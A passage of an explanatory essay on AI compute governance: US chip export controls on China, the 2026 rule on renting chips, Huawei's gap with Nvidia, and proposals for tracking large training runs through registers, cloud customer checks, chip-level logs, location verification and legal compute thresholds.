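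A second way for Chinese companies to get AI chips was to buy them through a subsidiary abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a sale to any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence, wherever the buyer is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the loophole may have been open for eighteen months, although Trump administration officials disputed that it had existed.

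Smuggling is harder to measure. At a congressional hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, a speaker cited a *Financial Times* estimate that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips. At that pace, smugglers would have moved less than a tenth as many chips in six months as BIS approved over the same length of time. The speaker added that BIS had learned of at least one smuggling case from a technology blog.

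The same speaker gave a larger figure for chips that came from TSMC, estimating that it had made enough for about 1.5 million advanced chips. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but in 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part that TSMC had made. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by March 2026. If both figures are roughly right, much of what looks like Chinese production may have used parts made in Taiwan.

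On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released an interim rule that deals mainly with renting AI chips. It took effect three days later, before the public had commented. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule's release, after acknowledging a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplies.

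BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, puts duties on several groups:

- **Chip sellers** need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- **Data centres** that start serving such customers later need a licence too. Those that already do so have ninety days to get one, until mid-February 2027, or they may lose access to future chips.
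- **Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil**, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, can get chips only under licence, unless they belong to an American company.
- **Chip factories and packaging firms** have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for certain customers is not a restricted one.

The rule leaves out systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

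The threshold for a significant volume is a combined TPP of 12 million, which a data centre reaches with about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed for ninety days, these would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 70% of what was needed to train DeepSeek-V3. Because the new rule adds up the performance of all the chips, it is closer than the earlier rules to what Heim wanted in 2023. He said then that a chip working with 100 others did not worry him but one working with 10,000 did, and that nobody had found a good way to write a rule about supercomputers by describing single chips.

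It also adds up the chips in linked data centres. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent a smaller number of chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training, where the chips must constantly exchange results, but much easier for inference, where each request can go to a different data centre.

Heim prefers renting chips out through the cloud, where the provider can cut a customer off, to exporting them. A government has little control over a chip once it has left the country. The policy as a whole is hard to reconcile with Heim's preference. The US government now restricts the rental of chips that someone outside China could switch off, while it licenses the sale of hundreds of thousands that Chinese companies would own outright. A sale gives away more control than a lease, although licences can come with conditions and an American official cannot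 easily switch off a data centre in Malaysia.

### How far behind is China?

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and its newest one is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it cannot pack circuits as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. China probably won't have its own EUV machines before 2030. Huawei is compensating by making larger chips and wiring thousands of them together. It also plans to stack circuits in layers from 2030, which Nvidia should be doing by 2028.

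Satellite images give a second measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on its roofs and used the heat these could remove to estimate the site's electrical power, and then the number of chips inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about fourteen times as much computing power.

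China is much closer to the United States in data-centre buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. Those figures cover data centres of every kind, and other estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen. Still, a gap of about two to one in power, compared with 25 to one in chip output, suggests that China lacks chips rather than power. In September 2026 Huawei also shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

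The figure of 25 overstates the gap between the two countries' AI companies, because it compares two manufacturers and leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled. The 2022 rule also did not cause all of the gap. TSMC was ahead of SMIC long before then, and the Dutch government was already keeping EUV machines out of China. Somala and Bye's explanation does support Heim's ranking of the two kinds of control. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was more certain about restricting the means of making chips than about restricting the chips themselves, which he called "more debatable". He favoured both on balance, though he would have preferred a treaty.

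The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller, at several months. In 2025, Heim wrote for RAND that Chinese models would probably match American ones and that the real American advantage was in total compute. A country with few chips can concentrate them on one good model, but it then has fewer left for serving users, running AI agents and trying out new ideas.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

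Critics say that export controls create the competitor they are supposed to prevent. In the early 2000s Washington tried to keep China two generations behind in computer processors, and *The End of Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that this made China try harder to build its own industry. Another CSIS paper, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, finds that the controls since 2022 have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance while making limited progress on their own goals.

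Supporters answer that China would have done this anyway. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points out that Xi Jinping called for technological self-reliance before the American chip controls began. But a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to accept a slower chip and unfamiliar software, whatever its government wants. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that analysts quoted by the state-run *Global Times* expect tighter rules both to limit access to advanced computing and to speed up the move to domestic chips.

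The argument about incentives matters less now than it once did, because Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Better machines would help it more than extra demand would. Selling H200s to China might therefore do little to slow Huawei, and would give Chinese laboratories a large amount of compute in the meantime. This could change if Chinese toolmakers succeed with EUV in the 2030s, helped by the money and urgency that the controls brought them.

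Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a September CSIS report, takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that controls can delay China but thinks they cannot secure lasting American leadership, and he wants narrower restrictions together with steady investment in domestic research and industry. Heim might not disagree about the delay, since he claimed only that compute governance would buy time. The dispute is over how much the delay is worth. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within a few years will value a four-year lead in chips far more than someone thinking about the chip industry of 2040.

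China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the rule on renting, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that controls would tighten if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). Three days later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a choice between making chip deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and judged that the government would more likely land between the two.

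## Can large training runs be tracked?

In June 2023 Heim was fairly hopeful that large training runs could be tracked, mainly because few organisations could attempt one. He told Wiblin and Harris that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, "probably less than 30", were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and checks on anyone who asked to use that many for six months. With the A100s of the time, 5,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed for six months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP.

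The usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, of which a training run puts perhaps 40% to use. Over 100 days, one chip therefore contributes

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 of them. In standard eight-chip servers they would draw some 37 megawatts before cooling. A developer with only 5,000 H100s would need nineteen months, by which time competitors would probably have released something better.

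It is hard to buy, house and power 29,000 chips without anyone noticing. Finding out who is using them, and for what, is harder. The main proposals differ in how much of this they would reveal:

| Method | What it would reveal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns how many | Proposed |
| Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers | Who rents how many, and for how long | Providers have the billing data; no general legal duty in the US |
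| Reports above a compute threshold | Which large models a developer has trained | Law in the EU and California |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Technically close; US bill pending |
| Training logs kept by the chip | What a developer trained on it | Research |

### Registers and customer checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which Heim recommended in the June interview, contains the most detailed early plan for a register. At the time, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or finer, so monitors could count AI chips as they left the production line. They would follow each chip through packaging to its first owner and enter its serial number in a directory, which owners would update whenever they resold or scrapped a chip. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible for them.

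Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty such mechanisms from an engineer's point of view and classes registers as "near-term", meaning they need development work but no new science. But a register begun now would have a gap, because companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023 and governments may be unable to locate many of them.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, an idea they borrowed from banking. A cloud company can work out how much computing a customer has used, in FLOP, from the chip-hours it bills, without looking at any code or data. As a customer neared a threshold, initially about the compute used to train GPT-4, the provider would have to establish who ran the company and who owned it, check the answers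 against official registers, and ask what the computing was for. It would report customers that fitted a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear or because they wanted far more compute than the leading models had used.

Tracking is weakest where it relies on the customer's stated purpose, because the provider often cannot see what is running. Providers do know how a customer's chips are networked and how much power they draw, and classifiers using signals like these have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise training as another kind of workload.

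Banking also shows that reporting rules can be poorly enforced and evaded. American regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985, when they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, as did attempts to evade the rules by splitting up large transactions. Compute customers could split up their work too. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information about this, but American competition law may not allow it.

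President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when he left office a year later. The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives data centres a strong reason to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent, but it is an export control and does not require any information about what an American company is training. Customer checks also do little to track developers such as Google, Meta and xAI, which train in their own data centres. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might keep the same records on themselves.

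Heim told Wiblin that if a developer moved abroad to avoid regulation, the United States could respond by sending chips only to countries that would enforce the same rules. Export controls would then be the backstop for domestic regulation, but the chip sales to China that Washington has approved since December 2025 weaken that backstop.

### Checking the chips themselves

Unlike these methods, Shavit's plan would show what a developer trained. It has three steps. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a *hash* of the copy, a short code that matches only that copy. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick some chips from the register, read the stored hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. To test a transcript, they rerun short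 stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust and check whether they get the same model.

They would not have to inspect every chip. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the forbidden run, the number of chips needed to catch the run with probability p is

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit imagined a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed within thirty days would occupy about 1,300 of them. Some would not have saved a snapshot in that time, so q is about 0.00012, and a 90% chance of catching the run takes about 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that is 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. (Strictly, a developer would have to go to twice the limit before the odds were this good, because snapshots from the permitted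 part of a run prove nothing.)

For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same formula gives only about 23 inspectors. But the number also rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips, which could soon reach ten million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei and Nvidia alone will make more than seven million chips in 2026.

The rest of the plan is harder than the inspections. Shavit had no proven way to stop a developer from forging a transcript, and researchers had already fooled earlier schemes of this kind. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, so some would have to be exempt, and a clean inspection would not show whether the exempt chips had been used for training. Heim said this would require a "proof of non-training", which he called an open research question.

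Later designs would have the chip count its own operations. The H100 already does this to help engineers find faults, but its owner can access the counters. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough to matter. In 2023 Heim was cautious about all such schemes, because in his experience "everything eventually gets broken" and the only question is the cost. He was more encouraged at his Washington talk in May 2025, where people had brought GPUs to demonstrate their ideas. He asked for more work on verifying what AI companies do, since "right now we just kind of trust them".

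Location checks are much closer to use. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

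CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chips' locations to be verified by inspection, company attestation or signals from the chip. In November 2026 the bill was being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said privately that they could track chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

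Such a check would help against smuggling but do almost nothing to track training, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass whether it was rented to a local hospital or a Chinese AI laboratory.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly chosen the simplest method, which is to make developers report on themselves.

| Law | Training compute | H100s needed for 100 days | Status in December 2026 |
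|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 29,000 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | 29,000 | Takes effect January 2027 |

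The executive order required developers to tell the government about planned runs, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, so a cluster of 29,000 could have trained a reportable model while falling below the threshold for clusters.

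In Europe, a developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also classify smaller models as systemic risks on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them.

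California and New York base their AI rules on both training compute and company size. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full safety framework. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act covering companies that had spent over $100 million on training compute, and later replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. Revenue is easier for a state to check, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train a very large model and avoid the heavier duties.

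Developers report their own compute figures. Ansari found no independent technical check on these figures in the American or European rules, and no way to confirm that a company had disclosed all its training runs.

### Does training compute measure risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that these laws count the wrong thing. None of them explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers have been poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and some known harms, such as leaking private data from the training text, occur in models far below either line. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had reached the American threshold at all. (By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 passed it fivefold a year later.)

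Her main evidence is that small models keep beating big ones. Falcon 180B, for instance, did worse than Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. That comparison overstates her case, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion, so Llama took around 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. Still, Meta overcame that fivefold disadvantage within eight months, which is a problem for any compute threshold fixed in law.

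In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its capabilities and capabilities predict its risk, each imperfectly. They defend it as an *initial filter*. Crossing the threshold should lead to a notification and safety tests, whose results should decide which precautions the developer has to take. They compare this to the EU's rules for online platforms, which impose extra duties at 45 million monthly users whether or not the platform has done any harm.

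Hooker prefers a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Heim and Koessler agree that regulators should update their thresholds and add other measures. But compute is still the best measure for a government that wants to hear about a model before training starts. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but a developer planning a run that costs tens of millions of dollars knows roughly how much compute it will use.

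The threshold still works as a filter despite most of Hooker's criticism. False alarms are a small burden, at least for companies this large. Her point about dangerous models that fall below the threshold is harder to answer and has become more important since 2024.

### Reinforcement learning, inference and scattered chips

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first run on a fixed body of text. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of, so measuring the total again for every new version seemed pointless.

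That advice soon became outdated, and legislators in California and the EU chose better by counting more than pre-training. DeepSeek reported that the reinforcement learning behind its R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 5% as many chip-hours as the base model. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, its chart showed reinforcement learning using roughly as much compute as pre-training. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of each would fall below an American-style threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by Heim and Koessler's count, but above it under California's SB 53, which includes reinforcement learning and other later modifications. The EU's count also covers fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

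Counting all the compute used before release still leaves out inference. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering, it uses a thousand times as much compute as for a thousand-token answer and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute stays the same. Heim and Koessler had acknowledged that pre-training might come to matter less, though they expected any such change to be gradual. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, months after they wrote. GPT-5 took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, so training compute is no longer a reliable way to rank models by capability, even when they still exceed a threshold.

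Knowing who has the chips is still useful here, because running many copies of a model that uses a lot of compute per answer also takes a large data centre. A reporting requirement for large clusters, like the one in Biden's order, would cover this use as well as training, and so would a register.

An outsider looking for one enormous building or cloud bill may miss a training run spread over several sites. The legal duty is unchanged, because the laws add up a run's FLOP wherever the computation takes place. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter post from the time of o1, described decentralized training as a second serious problem for the whole threshold approach. It argued that thresholds had been adequate for getting four or five big laboratories to talk to the government but would probably fail at anything more demanding.

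Training runs over the ordinary internet have been small so far. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1/1,700 of the American threshold. For now the more relevant case is a large company that links several of its own data centres with fast cables. The company can hardly hide that it owns them, but satellite images and power bills won't show whether they are training one model or several. Regulators would have to ask the company, and they would have no independent way to check its answer until something like Shavit's logs exists.
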